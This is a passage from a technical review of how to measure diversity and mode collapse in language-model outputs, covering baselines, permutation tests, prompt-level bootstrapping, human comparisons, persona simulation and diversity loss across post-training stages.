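Most of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, rather than forming the two clusters that the original paper reported, one around a river and one around a weaver. Claude Fable 5 labeled what each answer compared time to, and a river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers from the original paper's models and 80.5% of the newer answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. In the original paper's answers, the second most common comparison was a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The original paper based its claim on a two-dimensional plot, which can leave out most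 of the variance.

The labels undermine the description of the collapse but not the claim that it occurred, because one dominant metaphor with many rare alternatives is more concentrated than two equally common metaphors. However, collapse is easier to show with time than with most other topics in the new study, which produced more varied answers.

The count of models among the fifty most similar answers also lacks a baseline. If each model had its own separate set of answers, all fifty could come from one model. If the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them, fifty drawn at random from the 1,250 would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time, so they would include about 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models on average. The observed count of eight lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 varied writers.

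Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. However, one version of their paper is more cautious than the passages that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, which suggests that they revised it. This version describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and states that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". It also presents changes to training as one part of the solution, whereas the quoted version called for solutions at the training level. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed that conclusion, partly because rewording the prompts raised diversity scores.

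Qiu and colleagues take a different approach to convergence between models, using each model's similarity to itself as the reference. Their score is 1 if answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within models)

For 18 models, embeddings gave N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91, where 0.895 is the distance between random pairs, 0.176 the distance between answers from different models, and 0.101 the distance between answers from the same model. BLEU gave 0.34, so the models expressed similar content in different words. But the random pairs come from all prompts, so the baseline is again undemanding, and N is close to 1 even though answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model. If the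 random distance were 0.30, a plausible value for different ideas under one prompt, N would be 0.62.

An older version of the same model is another possible baseline. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families on 25 measures of content, wording and style. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures with a significant change within models, and answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 with a significant change between models. This supports the concern about repetition within models more than the concern about convergence between them.

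### The missing human answers

Most concern about collapse is about whether models are less varied than people, and the Hivemind study has no human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that does so in 80% of its answers may have collapsed, or it may reflect what people write. Even identical answers aren't conclusive, because if fifty people completed the phrase "as busy as a", most would probably write "bee".

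A matched comparison would take one answer from each of fifty people. Fifty answers from one person would match poorly because that person would remember earlier answers and avoid repeating them, while a model normally produces each answer without seeing the others. The people should also get the same prompt and length guidance as the model.

Several studies have compared models with people on other tasks, and they mostly point the same way:

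- Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Human judges and three automatic methods found the models' stories more similar to one another.
- Wenger and Kenett found the same on standard creativity tests, even after allowing for differences in how the responses were structured, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026).
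- *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) had models and people choose among fixed categories, which avoids the need for an encoder. People's choices were generally spread over a larger effective number of categories.
- *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared LLM-generated and human answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The average cosine was 0.535 for the LLM answers and 0.347 for the human ones. Overlap in vocabulary was also higher for the LLM answers, at 0.125 against 0.099.

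This is good evidence that models are often less varied than people, but it doesn't give a baseline for the Hivemind prompts. Human and LLM answers are also hard to match. In the survey, the LLM answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the human answers. Answers that each cover four common themes will overlap more than answers that each cover one, so part of the difference in cosine may arise because the LLM answers were more thorough.

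Collecting new human answers has become difficult because crowdworkers may use language models to write them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, suspected most submissions were LLM-generated, and did not report the results.

Contamination can hide part of a real difference. Suppose 20% of people would compare time to a river and a model does so 80% of the time. If the model wrote 40% of the supposedly human answers, 44% of those answers would make the comparison (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80%). The gap between model and people would appear to be 36 percentage points instead of 60.

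Discarding answers because they sound generic can cause the opposite error. It also removes people who really did think of a river, so the remaining group looks more varied than people are. Checks should therefore depend on how someone produced the answer rather than what it contains, and could use supervised sessions or typing records. Text from before chatbots became common is also safe, but it exists only for prompts that people answered at the time.

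### Testing for a difference in spread

Once there is a comparison group, a researcher still has to rule out chance. PERMDISP, a permutation test that Anderson published in 2006, tests whether groups have equal dispersion. For two groups of embeddings, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the centroid of each group.
2. Calculate the distance from each output to its own group's centroid.
3. Compare the average distances with an F statistic, which divides the variation between the group averages by the variation of distances within the groups.
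4. Shuffle the distances between the groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculate F.
5. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original one, whose F is at least as large as the original F.

Suppose three model answers lie 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from their centroid and three human answers lie 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 from theirs. There are 20 ways to divide the six distances into two groups of three. Only the original division and the same division with the groups swapped separate the averages this much, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With three outputs per group, the p-value can't be smaller than this, however large the difference. With five per group, it can be as low as 2/252, or 0.008. With fifty per group, there are too many divisions to list, so programs use a random sample of them.

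The shuffle should use embeddings from which their own group's centroid has been subtracted. Otherwise, if one model writes about rivers and another about thieves, each shuffled group would contain both topics and look more spread out than either real group. Programs differ in what they shuffle, so this is worth checking. The standard test uses unsquared distances, but a study that reports mean squared dispersion can use squared distances in step 2.

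#### Why PERMANOVA answers a different question

PERMANOVA is a related test that researchers often use on embeddings. It is designed to detect differences in location, meaning that the groups have different centroids. With g groups and n outputs in total, its statistic is

pseudo-F = (between-group sum of squares / (g − 1)) / (within-group sum of squares / (n − g))

If one model always writes "river" and another always writes "thief", the statistic reaches its maximum even though both models have collapsed completely. A significant result is therefore not evidence that one model is more varied than the other.

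A difference in spread can also affect the test when the centroids are the same. Suppose two models have the same true centroid, and we draw ten answers from one with a true dispersion of 0.5 and fifty from one with a true dispersion of 0.1. The centroid of the ten scattered answers will often land some way from the true one by chance. On average, the numerator is 0.43 and the denominator is 0.16, which gives a ratio of about 2.7, where equal dispersions would give about 1. If the smaller group has the lower dispersion instead, the ratio is about 0.4, and the test may miss a real difference in location. The ratio returns to about 1 when the groups are the same size, so it is better to draw the same number of answers from each model.

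Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, used PERMDISP to guard against this problem. They ran PERMANOVA and PERMDISP at 63 points in a model's network, with 9,999 permutations each, to find where descriptions of three kinds of symptom were best separated. They relied on PERMANOVA only where PERMDISP showed no significant difference in spread. This precaution is sensible, but a non-significant result does not prove that the spreads are equal. One group had only eight texts, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

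### Prompts as the unit of evidence

PERMDISP can show that two models differ in the variety of their answers to one prompt. Drawing thousands more answers to that prompt would make the result more certain, but it would not show whether the models differ on other prompts. For a claim about prompts in general, each prompt counts as one observation, however many answers it has.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a bootstrap over prompts:

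1. For each prompt, calculate the dispersion for both models and take the difference.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
3. Average the differences for the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Each prompt keeps its original answers, because resampling them would create duplicates. Using the difference between the two models on each prompt also prevents prompts that get a narrow range of answers from both models from adding noise.

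The same method works for a single average. Schaeffer and colleagues published the within-model dispersion for each of their twelve metaphor topics, and the mean is 0.191. A bootstrap over the topics gives a range of roughly 0.17 to 0.21. Although the study collected 9,000 answers, the uncertainty comes mainly from having only twelve topics, which also makes the bootstrap range slightly too narrow.

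It is usually better to add prompts than to collect more answers per prompt. Suppose the true difference between two models varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, and measuring it with fifty answers per model adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The table shows the standard error of the average difference, assuming the variance of the random error is inversely proportional to the number of answers.

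| Design | Answers per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 prompts, 50 answers each | 600 | 0.016 |
| 12 prompts, 500 answers each | 6,000 | 0.015 |
| 120 prompts, 5 answers each | 600 | 0.007 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same prompts barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 600 answers over ten times as many prompts cuts it by more than half. That leaves five answers per prompt, which is too few to describe a model's behavior on any one prompt and requires measuring spread with the mean pairwise distance.

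Schaeffer and colleagues followed this principle when they tested their reworded prompts. Each rewording had 108 comparisons, across twelve topics, three measures and three levels of grouping. They ran a separate test for each measure and level, with the topics as the observations, because the 108 comparisons reuse the same topics and treating them as independent would have exaggerated the evidence. If a rewording makes no difference, its chance of winning on all twelve topics is 1 in 2¹², or 0.00024, which is the smallest p-value their one-sided sign test can produce.

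Their baseline of different ideas is less certain for the same reason. With language-model labels, the typical cosine between different ideas exceeded 0.7 on 8 of 15 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, the true share of prompts above 0.7 could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

Resampling also cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts. Twelve requests for metaphors support a conclusion about metaphors, not about emails or business ideas. Similarly, a claim about language models in general needs a representative sample of models. The fifteen models in the new study came from only three companies, and models from one company may share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than fifteen unrelated models would.

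## Comparing prompts: which requests collapse, and whether different requests get the same answer

A model that repeats itself on one request may give varied answers to the next, so a comparison of prompts starts with a separate score for each one. The average of those scores is a useful summary, but it can hide collapse on individual prompts. Suppose one model has a centroid dispersion of 0.19 on every prompt, while another has 0 on half the prompts and 0.38 on the rest. Both average 0.19, but the second model has collapsed completely on half of its prompts. A plot with one dot per prompt shows this clearly. If there are too many prompts to plot, the lowest score, the median and the share of prompts below a stated value will also show it.

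Ranking prompts by their raw scores shows which ones get the most similar answers, but length, format and topic also affect the scores. Attributing the similarity to the model requires a baseline for each prompt.

### Twelve topics for a metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues fixed twelve topics before collecting any data and asked for a metaphor about each, changing only the topic in the prompt. Claude Fable 5 also sorted 100 answers per topic, drawn from all fifteen models, by their core idea. The last column shows how many equally common ideas would be as varied as the ones it found.

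| Topic | Dispersion within models | Dispersion, models pooled | Share of most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.144 | 0.301 | 68.0% | 1.63 |
| Change | 0.147 | 0.284 | 71.5% | 1.57 |
| The Internet | 0.152 | 0.279 | 62.5% | 2.40 |
| Hope | 0.158 | 0.322 | 24.0% | 4.42 |
| Ambition | 0.166 | 0.309 | 29.5% | 3.83 |
| Friendship | 0.185 | 0.332 | 36.0% | 2.84 |
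| Silence | 0.200 | 0.337 | 24.0% | 3.95 |
| Nature | 0.207 | 0.400 | 23.0% | 4.90 |
| Travel | 0.224 | 0.351 | 42.0% | 2.95 |
| Love | 0.226 | 0.378 | 41.0% | 3.31 |
| Beauty | 0.228 | 0.372 | 23.5% | 3.88 |
| Food | 0.254 | 0.431 | 24.0% | 4.33 |

Changing one word in the request from "time" to "food" raises the dispersion by 76%. Six of the topics have an average within-model cosine similarity above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence, and six fall below it. A study would report severe collapse if it used only the first three topics, and much milder collapse if it used only the last three.

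The rankings by dispersion and by ideas agree only partly. The two idea measures have rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.61 with dispersion within models, and 0.68 and 0.69 with pooled dispersion. The pooled figures are the fairer comparison because the ideas also come from all the models together.

Most of this agreement comes from the topics of time, change and the Internet, which have the lowest scores on every measure. Among the other nine topics, the correlations drop to about 0.3 for pooled dispersion and to 0.1 or less for dispersion within models. Hope has the fourth-lowest dispersion within models but the second-highest number of ideas, and travel is nearly the reverse. Nine topics are too few for a firm estimate, and the labels are imprecise. The most common idea about the Internet accounted for 73% of one sample of 100 answers and 52% of another. Still, these results suggest using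 dispersion to find badly collapsed prompts but not to rank the rest.

### One-word answers

One-word answers either match or don't, so comparing them doesn't require an encoder or a judge to decide what counts as the same idea. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested 105 models from more than twenty labs on 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each request up to eight times.

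Here too, the requests differed widely. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. "Oak" was 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" was 95% of those for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. For virtues, it was "honesty", with only 23%. When the request was simply to pick a word, 372 of 816 answers were "serendipity".

The favorites are not always the most common words in English. When asked for a vegetable, models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is more frequent in general text. The one-word limit does not explain the concentration either, since "oak" still led with 95% of answers without it.

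However, wording can matter a great deal. "Name a gemstone" produced one of the flattest distributions in the census, with "diamond" at 30% and "sapphire" at 27%. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead, "diamond" rose to 88%. A claim that a kind of request collapses should therefore be based on results from several wordings.

Models that avoid the favorite mostly agree on a second choice. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91% of answers were "mustard". Asking for something unusual mainly changes which answers dominate. In an earlier round with 44 models, a request for an unusual fruit produced 12 different fruits, versus 4 for the plain request, but "durian" and "rambutan" together made up 78% of the answers.

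These shares pool all the models, so they do not show how often each model repeats itself. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" when asked for a cheese and "mango" when asked for a fruit all eight times, while the usual answers were "cheddar" and "apple". Its answers in those categories had no variety, but adding it to a group of models would make the group more varied. Turning reasoning on also made answers more conventional in 22 of 25 models that let users turn it off.

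Unlike the Hivemind study, the census also includes a comparison with people. Around 2004, psychologists asked American undergraduates to list members of various categories. Parikh compared the students' first responses with the models' answers in 20 shared categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. "Orange" was the first fruit listed by 14% of students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

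The comparison is not a matched experiment, because the students were writing lists, came from one narrow population, and each gave one first response where a model gave eight answers. Counting only each model's most frequent answer removes the last difference. In the 14 categories with full data for people, the models' answers were then as varied as 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people. The difference in procedure alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

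One of the two exceptions shows how a human baseline can mislead. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States. Models, which have no home country, spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

### The same material in different stories

A model can also give varied answers to each request and still use the same material for all of them. Suppose it draws from the same fifty different stories whatever kind of story the user wants. Every prompt gets a high diversity score, and the problem appears only when the prompts are compared. If the between-prompt part of the dispersion is close to 0 for requests that should lead to different stories, the request is having little effect.

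Recurring details are harder to detect. A name such as Elias makes up only a few of the several hundred words in a story, so it barely changes either DISTINCT-n or an embedding. It is better to measure the share of outputs that contain each detail and compare it with the share in other text.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* applies this method to 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of five requests. Another language model extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. The study then selected the three names, seven professions and one setting that stood out as most common.

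At least one of these 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. More than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The 88.3% is hard to interpret on its own, because the study chose the words for being common in these same stories. The comparison with human writing is more convincing. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts had rates similar to those in the novels.

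The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 models, so the study could look for the source:

1. It counted the words in the web text used for pretraining. They were about as rare there as in the novels.
2. It trained a classifier to separate fiction from other text. In the fiction part of the web text, some of the words were about twice as common, which was still far below their rate in the generated stories.
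3. It ran the classifier on the post-training data, which yielded 78,958 stories. Only 3,053 of them contained any of the 11 words.
4. It compared the stages of post-training. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference tuning and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning.

A small part of the training data may therefore have had a large effect. The study suggests, but did not test, that this happened because many of the other post-training stories are fan fiction or contain adult content. A model that learns to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material may fall back on harmless stories about lighthouses. Confirming the effect of those 3,053 stories would require training a model without them and checking whether Elias disappears. The count is also approximate, since about a quarter of the passages that the classifier labeled as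 fiction in a test were not fiction.

The five requests were all rewordings of "write a story", so the results mostly describe one request. The study mentions similar behavior with more complex prompts but focuses on the simple ones. A stronger test of collapse across prompts would be to request a detective story, a comedy and a story set in a particular city, then count how many of the stories contain a lighthouse.

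### Prompts that differ only in the person

Researchers who simulate a survey describe a different person in each prompt, and the answers should vary accordingly. Both the spread of answers within a social group and the difference between groups matter. A model can fail by giving everyone in a group similar answers, by exaggerating the differences between groups, or by ignoring the descriptions.

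Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities, including Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. For each identity and question, they collected 100 free-text answers from people in the group and 100 from each model, which they told to speak from that group's perspective.

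They measured the variety of each set in four ways: the share of rare words and bigrams, the mean pairwise distance, the trace of the covariance matrix, and the number of different ratings after converting the answers to a five-point scale. The trace is the same measure as centroid dispersion, so on unit-length embeddings it gives almost no information beyond the mean pairwise distance. The models were less varied than people on nearly every measure for nearly every group. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 brought it up to the human level only on the share of rare words and bigrams, and that happened because its text had turned into gibberish.

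A hundred people who share a label differ in other ways, but the model received only the label and answered a hundred times. It might do better with a full description of each person. That possibility still matters, although these models are long out of date.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with 1,144 invented people, each described by 26 attributes such as age, occupation, politics and hobbies. Eight models each played every person, answering a 44-item personality questionnaire, rating 131 moral scenarios and writing three self-introductions. The detailed profiles did not prevent collapse, and its severity depended on the task. On the personality questionnaire, the role-playing model CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option 84% of the time and effectively used 1.4 of the five options, compared with 3.7 for real respondents. On the moral scenarios, it effectively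 used 4.3 options, more than any other model.

#### Does the variation follow the person or the label?

Xiao and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in the answers each demographic attribute explained, to find out what drove the remaining variation. This share is the spread between groups divided by the total spread, the same split that centroid dispersion uses, but applied to ratings instead of embeddings. Political leaning explained at most 0.5% of the variance in the moral ratings. For two groups of equal size, 0.5% would mean that their averages were about a seventh of a standard deviation apart. An earlier version of the paper said the variation followed coarse demographic stereotypes, but these figures do not support that.

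A small effect of the label does not prove that the model is portraying individuals, because the rest of the variation could be random. The self-introductions can be used to check this because each person has three. Differences between people accounted for 51% of the variance in linguistic features for Qwen3-4B and 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her, which wrote the most complex introductions by one geometric measure. The other 83% of MiniMax-M2-Her's variance was random variation between drafts for the same person. Researchers can run this check in any study of simulated people by generating several answers per person and separating the variation within people from the variation between them.

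Labels mattered much more when the questions asked directly about the labeled trait. All the models that closely followed their personality instructions put people with high and low levels of a trait more than six standard deviations apart. In research on real people, a gap of two standard deviations counts as very large.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that social labels can also have too much influence. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, they divided 2,000 respondents to an international values survey into three socioeconomic groups and had a small Llama model answer from their profiles. They compared the groups using the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The score was −0.02 for the real respondents and 0.19 for the simulated ones. The two studies used different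 attributes, questions and profiles, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do mean we can't assume which way a simulation will fail.

The second study then added events from each person's life, taken from a long-running British survey. It supplied relevant events in the prompt and trained a small add-on to the model for each person. Compared with a profile alone, this narrowed the gap between real and simulated variety within groups by 25% to 37% across three models. Supplying random events in the prompt, without the add-on, achieved between a third and nearly half of that improvement, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts and not from the person's own history.

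Adding detail to persona descriptions can also make simulated people more alike. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with descriptions that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. They measured the distance between a model's internal activations when it answered under different descriptions. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.4 to 5.9 with the added detail. These are distances between raw activations, so part of the fall could reflect shorter vectors instead of more similar directions.

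Their evidence from answers avoids that problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether the groups that disagreed most in real life also disagreed most in the simulation. For GPT-4o's ratings of websites, the correlation was −0.37, so groups with larger real disagreements tended to have smaller simulated ones. So a simulation can have a realistic total spread and still assign the differences to the wrong people.

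### How much variety a task calls for

Averaging over prompts makes sense only if the same kind of variety is desirable for all of them. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* argues that the amount and kind of variety that are desirable depend on the task, and sorts requests into eight categories. The last column of the table shows how well embedding distance matched people's judgments of whether two answers were meaningfully different.

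| Task | Example | What should vary | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | 0.43 |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer | 0.82 |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome | 0.59 |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | Not tested |
| Open design problem | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The approach | 0.66 |
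| Factual explanation | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | 0.79 |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on | 0.79 |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint | 0.79 |

Embedding distance did worst on questions with one correct answer, where two explanations can differ in wording and detail while agreeing on the fact. Language-model judges told which kind of difference to look for agreed with the majority of annotators on every pair in four of the categories, including this one. Each category had only 15 pairs of answers, so this is limited evidence of the judges' accuracy.

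The judges had no clear advantage over embedding distance in creative writing, the subject of much of the concern about collapse. Their correlations with people's judgments ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, and embedding distance, at 0.79, beat two of the three. People also found these pairs the hardest to judge, and their labels matched only 74% of the time. The taxonomy therefore seems most useful for deciding which prompts to score and what to compare in them, and it does not give a strong reason to abandon embeddings for stories.

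An evaluation should average scores within each category and report each category separately. Otherwise a model can improve its overall diversity score by becoming less reliable. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, general methods for increasing diversity produced, on average, about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. With instructions tailored to the category, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave a single answer to each of these questions.

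## Tracing where in training diversity is lost

Developers post-train a model in several stages, and some publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each one. Scoring every checkpoint with the same prompts, sampling settings, tokenizer and encoder shows at which stage diversity falls. Dividing each stage's change by the base model's score puts the changes on one scale, so they add up to the total loss.

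The change from the base model to the first post-trained checkpoint is the hardest to measure fairly, because a base model continues text instead of following requests. Researchers often write the first words of its answer or include a few examples in the prompt, so its prompt differs from the one given to later checkpoints. The chat template itself also lowers diversity. Comparisons among post-trained checkpoints avoid most of these problems.

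### An early comparison of training stages

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared two stages of post-training for models that summarize Reddit posts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on about 120,000 posts and their summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between two summaries, and used reinforcement learning to raise the fine-tuned model's reward. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

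Their within-prompt diversity is the score for the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over the posts. Their across-prompt diversity is the score for a single group of 500 summaries, one from each post. They calculated both with EAD, with mean pairwise distance, and with a classifier that predicts whether sentences from two summaries contradict or follow from each other.

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced diversity within prompts, as measured by EAD and mean pairwise distance. Diversity across prompts also fell, but much less. The classifier showed no meaningful difference in either case. The small drop across prompts suggests that the model uses some of the same style in posts about different things.

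Kirk and colleagues also checked whether the reward model's preferences were enough to cause that fall. They had the fine-tuned model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward. Measured by EAD and mean pairwise distance, the selected summaries varied across posts about as much as the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones, or more. The fall therefore probably comes from the reinforcement learning itself.

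The study did not measure the base model, so it cannot show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. It also found no meaningful differences when models followed general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures work better on short outputs and noted that models trained with reinforcement learning tend to write longer answers.

### Three training routes from one base model

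In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues published a much fuller comparison that includes the base model. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each checkpoint gave 16 answers to every prompt. All the post-trained checkpoints descend from the same base model by one of three routes:

- **Think** models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Their developers fine-tuned them on about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), with rewards for answers that a program can check.
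- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six of them, trained with different rewards, such as rewards for mathematics or code.

The table shows the change in mean pairwise distance at each stage and the distance remaining at the end, both as percentages of the base model's value.

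| Task | Think: fine-tuning, DPO, RL | Think keeps | Instruct: fine-tuning, DPO, RL | Instruct keeps | RL-Zero keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38 | −38, −23, −5 | 34 | 93 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | 37 | −49, −9, −4 | 37 | 100 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | 20 | −37, −44, 0 | 18 | 94 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | 30 | −39, +21, −37 | 45 | 95 |
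| Programming (HumanEval) | −73, −7, +9 | 28 | −73, −4, 0 | 23 | 105 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66, −13, 0 | 21 | −8, −48, −12 | 33 | 99 |

Over the 15 tasks, the mean pairwise distance averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. In a group of 16, centroid dispersion is 15/16 of the mean pairwise distance, so the corresponding values are 0.30, 0.11 and 0.10. The percentages in the table would be the same for centroid dispersion, because every value shrinks by the same factor.

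Both routes end at nearly the same level, but nearly all of Think's loss happens during fine-tuning, while Instruct also loses a lot during DPO. The DPO changes of −4 and −23 exaggerate this difference because both are percentages of the base value. Think had only 38% of the base value left when DPO began and lost about a tenth of that, while Instruct had 62% left and lost more than a third.

Instruct's −38 also combines two changes, because its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The average first fell by 62 points and then rose by 24. On the median task, the second round of fine-tuning restored 40% of the lost variety, so a loss during fine-tuning is at least partly reversible. We can't tell from the study how much variety the base model would have kept if its developers had used the broader data from the start.

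The stage that reduces diversity most also depends on the task. Fine-tuning caused nearly all of Instruct's loss on HumanEval, while DPO caused most of it on TruthfulQA. This may explain why earlier studies found the largest loss at different stages. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in story diversity at DPO, but fine-tuning caused most of the loss in Olmo 3's stories. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete outputs, and reports that fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

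RL-Zero's 93% partly reflects how little the training changed the model. On school mathematics, the six RL-Zero models answered correctly on 50% to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. But one RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, improved on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5% of single attempts. The mean pairwise distance over all its programs was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41, but only 0.07 among its correct programs, so most of the spread came from programs that failed.

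Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their test with the reasoning suppressed that the diversity loss lies in the trained weights, not in the output format. Summaries are an exception. Without reasoning, the final Think model's mean pairwise distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/Daily Mail articles. But the judge rated these summaries much lower, so some of the added variety probably came from errors.

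### Why the wording of stories seemed to become more varied

On stories, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the mean pairwise distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Post-training appears to have more than tripled the variety of wording, but the base model's stories may have been so repetitive that almost any fluent text would have scored higher. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this possibility, though their figures allow a rough check.

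Their EAD averages the scores for n from 1 to 5. In ordinary prose, the scores for n = 4 and n = 5 should be close to 1. Even if the other three scores were 0, the average would be about

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4

The base model's 0.23 is well below this, so many of its longer runs must be repeats. Most of the repetition is probably within individual stories, as when a model gets stuck in a loop. If the same text had recurred across the 16 stories, their mean pairwise distance would have been lower than 0.54.

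The results at other sampling settings fit this explanation. Low temperatures make loops more likely, and the base model's EAD on stories was 0.23 at the study's settings (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95), compared with 0.36 at the model's recommended settings (temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7). The four tasks where EAD dropped most at the study's settings also had the longest outputs, in which a loop can continue for longer.

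Much of the rise from 0.23 to 0.80 therefore comes from the end of this repetition, so it is weak evidence that the wording varies more between stories. Calculating EAD for each story separately would show how much of the rise the repetition explains. On school mathematics, where outputs are much shorter, EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the mean pairwise distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. They did this to separate the removal of wrong answers from a real loss of variety. If only the first value falls, training has removed errors without narrowing the correct answers.

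The table compares the base model with the final Think model. The last column is the fall in diversity among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | Base: all | Base: correct | Think: all | Think: correct | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 70% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 71% |
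| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 71% |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 95% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 65% |

The paper's summary gives lower shares of 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP. These may be averages over several models, but the paper doesn't explain how they were calculated. In both sets of figures, most of the narrowing in mathematics and instruction-following remains after wrong answers are excluded.

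For HumanEval, the reported share is under 10%, which suggests that nearly all the lost variety consisted of errors. This figure is less reliable because the base model wrote so few correct programs. The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

Another weakness of the split is that the two models' correct answers come from different problems. A problem counts only if the model solves it at least twice, so the base model contributes mainly easier ones. If easy problems allow fewer kinds of solution, the method understates how much diversity the correct answers have lost. Using only problems that both models solve at least twice would make the comparison fairer.

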